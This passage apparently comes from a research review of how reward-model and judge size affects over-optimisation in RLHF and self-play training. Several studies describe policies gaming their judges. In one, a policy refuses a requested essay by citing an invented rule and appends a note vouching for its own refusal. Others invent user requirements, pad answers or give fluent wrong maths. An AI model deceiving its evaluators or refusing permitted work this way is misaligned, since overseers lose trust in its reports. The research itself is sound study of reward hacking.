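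High gold ratings also went with repetitive writing. When the judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only run's best snapshot had the same opening line. The gold model compares two stories written for the same prompt, so it cannot penalise repetition across prompts.

The results on judge size are less open to these objections, because answer-only judges of different sizes were trained the same way and produced the same form of output. But as in Gao's experiments, mistakes that the larger proxies share with the gold model could exaggerate the benefit of size.

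### When the gold model is fooled too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a gold model that reasons and reached nearly the opposite result. The gold model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. They then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, using GRPO without a KL penalty.

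With answer-only judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, size had much the same effect as in Gao's experiments with reward models. Larger judges generally delayed the downturn and led to a higher peak, but every policy had over-optimised severely by the end of training, even with a KL penalty.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score instead kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one policy trained with these judges, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it had learned to deceive the gold model. Asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, it refused, citing an invented rule against writing essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response and added a note saying the refusal was correct. The gold model accepted the invented rule and scored the response 9, the highest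 score.

All 100 outputs that the researchers inspected followed this strategy, and it still worked when they reworded the gold model's prompt. It also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's answers to the baseline model's about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark.

In this run, the policy stopped doing what users asked while both the proxy and gold scores rose, so the gold curve showed no sign of over-optimisation. The judge had first learned to imitate the gold model's written reasoning, so it may have passed on the gold model's weaknesses. Reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning led to the same over-optimisation as answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges this way, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

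Liu and colleagues also varied how long an 8-billion-parameter judge reasoned. They measured its agreement with the gold model on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Reasoning effort | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement with the gold model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

The low-effort judge led to the most severe over-optimisation, and policies trained with the high-effort judge had the highest gold scores on average. But the Llama policy's deception makes high gold scores poor evidence that longer reasoning improved the answers.

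Agreement alone does not explain the difference between reasoning and answer-only judges. In one experiment, the gold model wrote specific criteria for each instruction, and a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge used them. Its agreement was 89.7, slightly higher than that of the high-effort reasoning judge, but policies trained with the answer-only judge still over-optimised.

The pattern was the same with pairwise judges, although training took about six times as long. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge learned to invent user requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real.

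### Mathematics, where a program can check the answer

On mathematics problems, a program can compare the policy's answer with the correct one, so measuring true quality does not require another judge. Reasoning judges have had some success on tasks with checkable answers. *StepWiser* (2025) describes a judge that reasons about each part of a solution and was trained on whether attempts continued from that part tended to succeed. It provided better rewards for training policies than existing methods, and both the reasoning and the reinforcement learning contributed to its performance. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports that training a policy on a reasoning judge's verdicts, without access to correct answers, improved its results on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. That improvement is relative to the starting policy, so it does not show whether an answer-only judge would have done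 as well.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) studied the effect of judge size, using answer-only judges. Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judges were chat models with no extra training for the task. Each judge was given a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was right. The table covers the smaller policy on held-out problems, at the start of training and after 150 steps.

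| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

Within each model family, the larger judge ended up accepting a smaller share of wrong solutions. But the share also varied a great deal between families, even among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most of the wrong solutions that the judges accepted were fluent and contained an ordinary mistake. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

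Larger judges limited the damage in these runs, but no judge produced a detectable improvement in accuracy. When Wang instead rewarded the 1.5-billion-parameter policy for solutions that were actually correct, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges had held it back. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, even that reward made no detectable difference within 150 steps.

Wang also tested whether the judge's lead over the policy matters more than the judge's own ability. A 3-billion-parameter judge is about six times as large as the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, while a 7-billion-parameter judge is about five times as large as the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. If the lead mattered more, the smaller policy should have needed at least as many steps as the larger one to make its judge accept half of the wrong solutions it would originally have rejected. It needed less than a third as many.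 This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more, though 12 combinations of judge and policy were too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

All but one of those judges were at least as large as the policy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) covers a judge weaker than the policy, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Wang, weakening the judge further in those experiments made the policy exploit it faster.

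## Training runs on human preference data with reward models of several sizes

The experiments in this section use reward models of different sizes trained on human preference data, and the policies are assessed by people or independent benchmarks instead of a gold model. The results therefore reflect disagreement between labellers and are less likely to favour a large proxy just because it resembles the judge.

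The results of these runs are noisy. If people compare 1,000 pairs of answers from two equally good policies, random variation alone can easily move the win rate 3 percentage points from 50%. Reducing that margin to 1 point takes nearly 10,000 comparisons. Two training runs with identical settings can also produce different policies, because the random seed affects which answers the policy samples. Repeating runs takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning on a 6.7-billion-parameter policy took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days. The larger reward model is also often paired with a larger policy or a different KL penalty, which makes the effect of reward model size hard to isolate.

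### Checking one preference model with another

Bai and colleagues checked the preference model that trained the policy against a second one trained on separate data, so they didn't need new labels. The two models' scores diverged after about 150,000 samples. The researchers ran this test with seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the one before. In one set of runs, policies of all seven sizes trained against the same 52-billion-parameter preference model. In the other, each policy trained against a preference model of its own size. Checking models of all seven sizes then scored every policy.

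Bai and colleagues concluded that larger preference models are more robust. In one supporting result, policies trained against small preference models eventually scored poorly with a 52-billion-parameter checking model, compared with policies of the same size trained against a 52-billion-parameter preference model. However, the checking model had the same size and pretraining as the larger training model, so the two may have made the same errors.

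When all the policies were scored after 200,000 samples, scores from larger checking models rose more with policy size. Larger preference models therefore seem better at telling strong policies from weak ones, but this doesn't show how long their scores stay reliable when a policy is trained to maximise them. The runs also limited answers to 32 tokens, which left little room for padding.

For their final policies, Bai and colleagues asked people to compare snapshots from different points in training. The preference model's scores predicted much more improvement than people's choices showed. Over-optimisation caused only part of this gap. Another part arose because the preference model had scored single replies in existing conversations, while the raters held whole conversations with the policies. When the researchers used the preference model to score those conversations instead, a large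 part of the gap disappeared.

Bai and colleagues also measured static accuracy. On their helpfulness data, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy about twice as much as doubling the model's parameters. Stiennon and colleagues had found that doubling the model's size helped more on summaries. When Bai and colleagues trained on those summary comparisons, accuracy changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. How much a larger preference model helps therefore depends on what it has to learn.

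### Summaries judged by people

Stiennon and colleagues had people judge summaries from systems with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller system's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, and the larger system's about 70% of the time. Adjusting for length lowered these figures by about 5 points. The 9-point difference includes the effect of the larger policy.

The two reward models differed less on fixed tests. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 82.8% of the time. A separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. On news summaries, which neither model had trained on, the smaller model agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time and the larger model 66.5%. Labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of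 the time, so an even larger model would have had little room to improve on this test.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared their reward models with a cruder proxy, ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. They used best-of-n to select summaries by ROUGE or by a reward model, then had people judge the results. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, including an early 1.3-billion-parameter version trained on about three quarters of the data. A very limited proxy therefore fails early by human judgement, but this comparison doesn't show how much enlarging a fairly good reward model helps.

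### Larger reward models with the policy held fixed

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, each used to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4 supplied about 61,000 preference labels, and the researchers tested the policies on 11 benchmarks covering skills such as reasoning, coding and instruction following.

PPO raised the average score from 56.8 to 62.2 with the 13-billion-parameter reward model and to 62.8 with the 70-billion-parameter one. The extra 0.6 points is hardly more than the variation between runs, since the paper also reports a score of 61.7 for the smaller reward model in the same set-up. The gain on GSM8K was clearer, from 53% to 58%. That test has 1,319 problems, so the choice of problems alone is unlikely to explain a 5-point gap, though the random seed could account for some of it.

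The larger reward model had a bigger advantage in best-of-16 sampling than in PPO training. On the benchmarks that require long answers, the answers it selected averaged 61.1, compared with 56.9 for the smaller one. With PPO, the larger model improved the policy by only a small part of that difference.

Training the reward models on a larger mixture of datasets changed which benchmarks the larger model improved. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 25.7% to 31.6% with the larger model, compared with a gain of 0.6 points on the original data. GSM8K rose only from 51.0% to 51.5%, and the average over all benchmarks rose by just 0.2 points. On the RewardBench accuracy test, the 70-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture did worse than the 13-billion-parameter one. The researchers suggest that its extra capacity let it fit noise in the data.

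The choice of training prompts could matter more than the reward model's size. In a further experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 61.3 before training, 64.9 after training with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and 65.8 after training with a 70-billion-parameter one. When the researchers added mathematics and coding prompts, the policy trained with the 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 58.9, lower than before training.

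In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters, using each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy. They trained the reward models on a mixture of chat preferences and mathematics and code answers labelled correct or incorrect. The table gives the policy's average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and general knowledge. The score before training was 50.7.

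| Algorithm | Answers sampled per prompt | 9-billion reward model | 32-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model did better in all four comparisons, so chance is a less likely explanation, although Hou and colleagues report no repeated runs. Its lead with 16 answers per prompt was about half its lead with 4. A developer can therefore get part of the benefit of a larger reward model by sampling more answers.

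On AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of general helpfulness, the smaller reward model had a clear advantage. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one overfitted noise in the preference data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* offers a similar possible explanation for its 70-billion-parameter model. Neither paper tests this, for example by training both sizes on cleaner labels.

### One policy and four reward models

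In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 pairs came from public datasets with human labels, and language models generated the rest. The researchers then used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy, which they had already trained to reason about mathematics and code. They used a form of GRPO with no KL penalty.

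The policies were evaluated on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user requests. Scores can be calculated with or without style control, a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting. With style control, the 72-billion-parameter reward model produced the best policy. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model scored substantially higher without style control than with it, so much of its apparent quality came from style. It had learned to raise its reward by writing longer answers, whereas answer length stayed much steadier with the 72-billion-parameter model.

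The policy trained with the largest reward model also scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, than the one trained with the smallest. This is about one more correct answer per attempt. On code benchmarks, the reward model's size changed scores by less than 1 point.

The prompts in this training contained no mathematics, so the larger reward model can't have improved the AIME score by grading solutions. Wang and colleagues observed that RLHF made their models less repetitive and less wordy, which helped them reason. A reward model that favours long answers could undo some of that benefit.

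The researchers don't attribute success to size alone. The reward models' RewardBench scores ranged only from 92.0 to 95.2, and a higher score did not always lead to a better policy. They think a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation matters more than small differences in accuracy at this level. Training also often became unstable or collapsed when the prompts were unlike those the reward model had seen.

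The researchers tried several ways to stabilise training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model. All the runs in the table used a small KL penalty, and the scores are from each run's best checkpoint before training collapsed.

| Method | Step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard with style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Every answer given equal weight, whatever its length | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
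| The same, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

Limiting the rewards kept training stable for another 400 steps. The ordinary Arena-Hard score rose by 2.1 points, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.8 and the AIME score by 2.0. These are small differences between single runs, but they suggest that preventing collapse does not necessarily stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's stylistic biases.

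With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these methods, and adding them slightly lowered most scores. Those runs used a different policy, with 8 billion parameters, so the reward model may not be the only reason they were stable. The comparison of four reward models did not use these methods. The smallest model might have done better with them, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of size.

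### Instability in very small models

*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) investigated why PPO has a reputation for failing with very small models. The researchers trained five policies of 70 to 410 million parameters on three kinds of text: children's stories, news and encyclopaedia articles. Each reward model started as a copy of the policy it would train, so the two were the same size. No people labelled the data. The researchers made the worse answer in each pair by cutting a text short, shuffling its sentences or swapping in a continuation from another text.

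They traced the failures to three causes, two of them unrelated to the quality of the reward model. The first was a software fault. The researchers trained small add-on weights, called adapters, instead of the full model, and some versions of the software silently froze them, so PPO appeared to run but changed nothing. The second was low numerical precision. PPO divides an answer's probability under the current policy by its earlier probability, and in models below 200 million parameters, rounding errors could push this ratio above a million within the first few steps. The third was extreme rewards, which made the policy produce incoherent text.

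The researchers fixed the frozen adapters, used higher precision, limited the rewards and restored the last good weights whenever an update produced invalid numbers. All 15 combinations of model and text then finished training, but only three policies improved significantly, and one got significantly worse.

| Policy | Text | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million | Children's stories | 59.9% |
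| SmolLM2, 360 million | Children's stories | 59.7% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | Encyclopaedia | 56.5% |
| Pythia, 410 million | Encyclopaedia | 39.9% |

Haque and colleagues argue that success depends less on parameter count than on whether the policy already writes fluently and whether the reward model can tell good text from bad. They measure fluency by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. Every sizeable gain came from a policy that started with a perplexity below 20. But fluency alone was not enough, since three of the eight policies below that threshold failed to improve, all of them on news.

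The win rates come from the scores of the same reward models that trained the policies, so they measure how well the policies optimised those scores, not whether their writing improved. The policy with the 39.9% win rate lost on the measure it was trained to raise, so it failed to optimise the reward rather than over-optimising it. An unstable run with a small reward model is therefore weak evidence that the policy has exploited flaws in that model. The instability may come from the software, the arithmetic or the policy itself.

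### Why the gains differ between studies

The table gives the difference between results with the larger and the smaller reward model. Positive numbers favour the larger one.

| Study | Policy size | Reward model sizes | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Human preference over reference summaries | About +9 points, including the larger policy's effect |
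| *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, GPT-4 labels | 13 billion | 13 and 70 billion | Average of 11 benchmarks | +0.6 |
| | | | GSM8K | +5.0 |
| | | | AlpacaEval 2.0 | +0.6 |
| The same, mixed data | 13 billion | 13 and 70 billion | Average of 11 benchmarks | +0.2 |
| | | | GSM8K | +0.5 |
| | | | AlpacaEval 2.0 | +5.9 |
| The same, newer policy | 8 billion | 8 and 70 billion | Average of 11 benchmarks | +0.9 |
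| Hou and colleagues | 9 billion | 9 and 32 billion | Average of 5 benchmarks | +0.6 to +1.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 billion | 7 and 72 billion | AIME 2025 | About +3 |
| | | | Code benchmarks | Within 1 point |

In the studies that hold the policy fixed, each doubling of the reward model's size adds between 0.1 and 0.9 points to the benchmark averages. These gains aren't comparable with the gold-model result for judges of short stories, where each doubling led to a 69% win rate. A policy that writes slightly better answers to every prompt can win most comparisons without solving any more mathematics problems. Benchmark averages also include skills that this kind of training barely affects. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, for example, scores for factual knowledge stayed within about a point of the starting policy's.

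The benefit of size also depends on how hard the policy optimises. Using their gold model, Gao and colleagues found that a larger proxy made little difference early in training and more later on. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* provides similar evidence from benchmarks. As the researchers weakened the KL penalty, average performance with the 13-billion-parameter reward model dropped sharply. Performance held up better with the 70-billion-parameter model, which gave its best results with a weaker penalty. The main comparison used a penalty suited to each reward model and stopped training after one pass through the prompts, so failure with the smaller model was unlikely. Wang and colleagues trained with no penalty, which may partly explain why their smallest reward model did so badly.

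Even with the 70-billion-parameter reward model, longer training eventually lowered scores on some benchmarks. When the researchers extended training to three passes, the policy's ability to follow precise instructions peaked halfway through the first pass, and its GSM8K score peaked at the end of that pass. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 score was still rising at the end of the third pass, probably because the benchmark's judge shares the GPT-4 preferences that the reward model had learned.

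Larger policies may have less to gain from any reward model. Hou and colleagues kept a 32-billion-parameter reward model fixed and increased the policy from 9 to 200 billion parameters. The average gain on reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points. Gains also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, which suggests that the decline was not only due to the reward model being too small for the largest policy. Larger policies start with higher scores, which leaves them less room to improve.

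Bai and colleagues saw the opposite trend at smaller sizes. RLHF lowered their small models' scores on general language tests without worked examples, but raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. The tests covered skills that the training did not target, and small models tended to lose these skills as they learned to score higher on the preference model. Comparing reward models at only one policy size may therefore give a poor estimate of the gain for a much larger or smaller policy.

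## Self-play experiments with small and large preference models

PairRM, the pairwise preference model used to obtain several well-known self-play results, has only 0.4 billion parameters. Its developers built it on DeBERTa-V3, an encoder language model that does not generate text, and trained it on human preference data. Wu and colleagues used PairRM with SPPO to train policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters, about twenty times the size of PairRM.

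Training took three rounds, each with about 20,000 new prompts. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt, PairRM compared every pair of answers, and the policy then trained on the answers with the highest and lowest average scores. No person or stronger language model supplied answers or preferences during these rounds. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates and average answer lengths in characters.

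| Policy | Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Start | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |
| | 1 | 24.8% | 23.5% | 1,855 |
| | 2 | 26.9% | 27.6% | 2,019 |
| | 3 | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Start | 22.9% | 22.6% | 1,899 |
| | 1 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 1,962 |
| | 2 | 35.2% | 36.0% | 2,021 |
| | 3 | 38.8% | 39.9% | 2,066 |

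The final Llama policy scored above Llama 3 70B Instruct, which has a length-controlled win rate of 34.4%. The Mistral policy rose from 12.6 to 23.3 on Arena-Hard, but its other gains were small. It went from 7.51 to 7.59 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, and from 41.9% to 42.7% accuracy on GSM8K. Training with PairRM produced answers that a judge prefers but did not noticeably improve the policy's mathematics.

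### How so small a model can teach

A preference model only has to pick out good answers from those the policy writes, not write them itself, and Mistral already wrote better answers some of the time. When Wu and colleagues used PairRM to pick the best of 16 answers from the policy before SPPO training, the length-controlled win rate rose from 17.1% to 22.5%. After one round of SPPO, the policy exceeded 22.5% with a single answer per prompt.

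Training only on the top and bottom of five answers also avoids the pairs with the closest scores. If the preference model's errors are normal and independent of quality, as in the simplest theory, the highest- and lowest-scored of five answers differ in true quality by about twice as much, on average, as two random answers ranked by the same model. Noise in the estimated win rates also seems to matter little. Estimating each win rate from two answers instead of five changed the third-round result from 28.5% to 28.3%.

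The policy also may not have moved very far. Wu and colleagues set SPPO's step size η to 1,000, so the training target makes an answer that wins 59% of its comparisons e^90 times as likely. One pass through the prompts at a low learning rate is unlikely to get close to that, so the learning rate and the number of steps probably determined how far the policy moved in each round. In Gao's experiments, the size of the proxy made little difference when the policy had moved only a short distance, and three rounds of SPPO may still fall within that range.

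PairRM may also be more capable than its size suggests. Wu and colleagues cite benchmark results on which it does about as well as UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. Parameter count is a poor guide to capacity when two preference models differ in design and training data.

### Three losses, one preference model

Wu and colleagues also trained Mistral against PairRM with repeated rounds of DPO and the related IPO loss. The table compares the three losses. Mistral's GSM8K accuracy was 41.9% before training.

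| Loss | Length-controlled win rate, rounds 1 to 3 | Average length, round 3 | GSM8K, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8%, 24.2%, 22.3% | 2,189 | 32.3% |
| IPO | 23.8%, 21.1%, 20.1% | 2,760 | 37.5% |
| SPPO | 24.8%, 26.9%, 28.5% | 2,163 | 42.7% |

According to PairRM, each new policy beat the one before it under all three losses, and the final IPO policy beat the final SPPO policy. The AlpacaEval judge instead ranked the final SPPO policy 8 points above the final IPO policy. IPO therefore over-optimised PairRM from the second round onwards, while SPPO was still improving. How long a small preference model remains useful depends on the loss as well as the model.

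Wu and colleagues attribute IPO's success with PairRM to a bias towards long answers, but in their best-of-16 results PairRM shows no simple preference for length among ordinary answers from one policy. The answers it picked from the untrained Mistral policy averaged 1,529 characters, against 1,676 for unselected answers. It also picked slightly shorter answers from a public DPO-trained policy that already wrote long ones. The bias may appear only when PairRM compares answers from different policies, or IPO may have lengthened the answers for some other reason.

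The researchers chose each method's settings using win rates judged by PairRM itself on held-out prompts. This may have put IPO at a disadvantage, because the settings that exploit PairRM most would also look best by that measure.

Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO had not over-optimised, because picking the best of 16 answers with PairRM still raised the final policy's score from 28.5% to 32.1%. PairRM could evidently still rank that policy's better answers above its worse ones. However, the gain had shrunk from 5.3 points before training to 3.6 after it, and the test could not show how many more rounds would help.

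### Preference models of 2 and 8 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a capacity experiment in self-play. They trained preference models of 2 and 8 billion parameters on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons. At each size they built a reward model and a general preference model, which represents each answer as a vector. They used each of the four models to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, once with SPPO and once with their own variant, General Preference Optimization (GPO). GPO uses the log-odds of winning where SPPO uses the probability, so an overwhelming win counts for much more than a clear one. The table shows the results after the third round.

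| Method | Preference model | Size | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Reward model | 2 billion | 40.0% | 42.1% | 2,136 |
| SPPO | Reward model | 8 billion | 42.6% | 40.9% | 1,948 |
| SPPO | General | 2 billion | 36.1% | 45.6% | 2,498 |
| SPPO | General | 8 billion | 39.5% | 41.6% | 2,385 |
| GPO | Reward model | 2 billion | 42.2% | 44.2% | 2,151 |
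| GPO | Reward model | 8 billion | 40.4% | 38.6% | 1,969 |
| GPO | General | 2 billion | 37.7% | 48.3% | 2,582 |
| GPO | General | 8 billion | 39.0% | 41.5% | 3,249 |

With SPPO, the larger reward model raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points, lowered the raw win rate by 1.2 points and made answers about 9% shorter. Results were similar across the twelve comparisons between the two sizes over all three rounds. The larger model led to a higher length-controlled win rate in eleven, a lower raw win rate in ten and shorter answers in eleven. Averaged over all twelve, it raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.1 points. After one round of SPPO with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, answers were shorter than the starting policy's.

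These numbers suggest that the larger preference models rewarded length less. Nvidia's comparison of four reward models is consistent with this, since the smallest one produced a policy that gained much of its score from long answers. However, the twelve comparisons come from only four pairs of runs, and the preference models differed in more than size. Zhang and colleagues built the smaller ones on Gemma and the larger ones on Llama 3.1, a close relative of the policy. A difference in how the two families treat length would produce the same pattern.

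The advantage of size also depends on the judge. The win rates in the table come from GPT-4 Turbo. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the policy trained by SPPO with the 2-billion-parameter reward model had the higher length-controlled win rate, at 66.8% against 63.7%. With GPO, the smaller reward model was ahead by 9 points, and it was ahead in every round with both methods. Because the larger model's advantage reverses with the judge, it is weak evidence that people would prefer the answers.

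A larger preference model did not delay the turning point in these runs. With GPO, both policies trained with 8-billion-parameter models lost length-controlled win rate in the third round, while both policies trained with 2-billion-parameter models were still gaining. The policy trained with the larger reward model lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance. The decline with the larger general preference model looks more serious, because the policy's average response length jumped from 2,115 to 3,249 and its MT-Bench score fell from 8.13 to 7.54, below the starting policy's 8.03. This resembles over-optimisation, but confirming it would require the preference model's own scores.

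At both sizes and with both methods, the general model, which has the more expressive output, led to a higher raw win rate in the third round than the reward model, but also to longer answers and a lower length-controlled win rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a vector can capture the value of an answer that is helpful, detailed and well written all at once, and that such answers are naturally longer. The vector could equally be better at capturing a preference for length.

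They tried to deal with length by dividing the change in each answer's log-probability by the answer's length. After one round with the 2-billion-parameter models, the general model and the reward model scored almost the same, at 45.6% and 45.5% with GPT-4o-mini as judge. But answers did not get shorter, and both scores were lower than the 55.7% and 53.2% that ordinary GPO had reached after one round with the same judge.

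Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of SPPO, using PairRM as the preference model. Their result of 38.8% is 3.8 points below the result with the 8-billion-parameter reward model and 0.7 points below the result with the general model of the same size, but above the result with the 2-billion-parameter general model. These gaps are rough because the two teams' settings may differ, but they make a large effect of size over three rounds unlikely.

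### What happens after the third round

To see how long PairRM remains useful, Tang and colleagues repeated Wu's Mistral experiment and continued it for nine rounds.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 24.0% | 1,802 |
| 2 | 28.4% | 27.4% | 1,909 |
| 3 | 29.2% | 29.8% | 2,051 |
| 4 | 28.5% | 30.2% | 2,257 |
| 5 | 27.9% | 30.1% | 2,301 |
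| 6 | 28.0% | 31.0% | 2,435 |
| 7 | 25.5% | 28.3% | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.9% | 28.3% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.5% | 28.6% | 3,402 |

The length-controlled win rate peaked in the third round, where Wu and colleagues had stopped. The raw win rate peaked later, in the sixth, because answers kept getting longer. After nine rounds the policy was still well above its starting win rate of 17.1%, so over-optimisation had undone only part of the improvement.

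PairRM's errors may not be the only cause of the decline. The 60,000 prompts are enough for only three rounds of 20,000, so the later rounds presumably reused them. Nobody has published the same nine-round experiment with a larger preference model, which would show whether size changes when the decline begins. Zhang and colleagues ran only three rounds, and the decline with PairRM began later than that.

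### A penalty in place of a larger model

Tang and colleagues argue that a penalty for moving away from the reference policy can provide much of the benefit of a larger preference model. Their penalised version of SPPO, called RSPO, reached 35.4% after three rounds with PairRM and the Mistral policy, compared with 29.2% for the best of the nine SPPO rounds. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RSPO reached 43.7%, compared with Wu's 38.8%.

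They also trained Llama with Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter general preference model. They report that SPPO with that model performed about as well as RSPO with PairRM, and they report an improvement of 0.44 points with the larger model. It is unclear whether this is RSPO's gain from switching from PairRM or its lead over SPPO when both used the larger model. Either way, RSPO with the larger model scored about 44%.

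| Llama-3-8B-Instruct after three rounds | PairRM, 0.4 billion | General model, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO, no penalty | 38.8% | About 44% |
| RSPO, with penalty | 43.7% | About 44% |

By these figures, a preference model twenty times as large adds about 5 points without a penalty and almost nothing with one, which supports the claim that size and the penalty are substitutes. But Zhang and colleagues had used the same general preference model with SPPO on the same starting policy and reached only 39.5%. If their figure is right, the larger model adds less than a point even without a penalty, so size has hardly any benefit for the penalty to replace.

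The penalty also needed tuning. For Mistral, which used a mixture of forward and reverse KL, cutting the forward KL weight from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the win rate from 35.4% to 32.2%. For Llama, reverse KL alone worked best, while forward KL alone reached at most 36.8%, worse than no penalty. For Gemma-2-2B, the tuned penalty raised the win rate by only 1.3 points, from 50.5% to 51.8%. SPPO had no comparable setting to tune, so part of RSPO's lead may come from choosing the best of several runs.

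It is also doubtful that the penalty worked by protecting the policy from PairRM's errors. RSPO already had its large lead on Mistral in the third round, before SPPO began to decline. PairRM also preferred the penalised policy to the SPPO policy in 57% of comparisons, whereas the penalised policy should have scored lower with PairRM if the penalty had only kept it from exploiting PairRM. The penalty seems to have improved the policy's results with both PairRM and the judge.

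Greater variety in the answers may be part of the explanation. Tang and colleagues measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt overlapped in wording. Overlap rose slightly over three rounds of SPPO, from 0.751 to 0.758, but fell from 0.747 to 0.714 with the combined penalty. More varied answers give the preference model more to choose between, so the policy can learn more from each round. This benefit is different from that of a more accurate preference model.

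The gain is much smaller when measured with ArmoRM, a reward model that rates answers on several qualities. The penalised policy's overall score was 0.719, compared with 0.716 for the SPPO policy and 0.706 for a policy trained with repeated DPO. On Llama, the penalised policy's answers were also 21% longer than the SPPO policy's, and the length correction removes only part of the judge's bias.

### Much larger judges

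Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) uses a generative judge in place of a small trained preference model. Tsai and colleagues reimplemented the practical version from its published description for experiments run in 2024 and reported in 2026. In each of three rounds, the policy writes five answers to each prompt and a stronger teacher model supplies a sixth. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 6, and the policy trains with the DPO loss on pairs whose scores are far enough apart.

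The experiments compared GPT-4o as judge with an open-weight model from the policy's own family. The open-weight judge was Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) for the Llama policy and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion) for the Mistral policy. The win rates below are length-controlled and measured against GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o also picked the winners, so these win rates are not comparable with the figures earlier in this section.

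| Policy | Judge in training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 31.7% | 37.4% | 40.0% | 40.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | GPT-4o | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| | Mistral Large 2, 123 billion | 6.8% | 16.4% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

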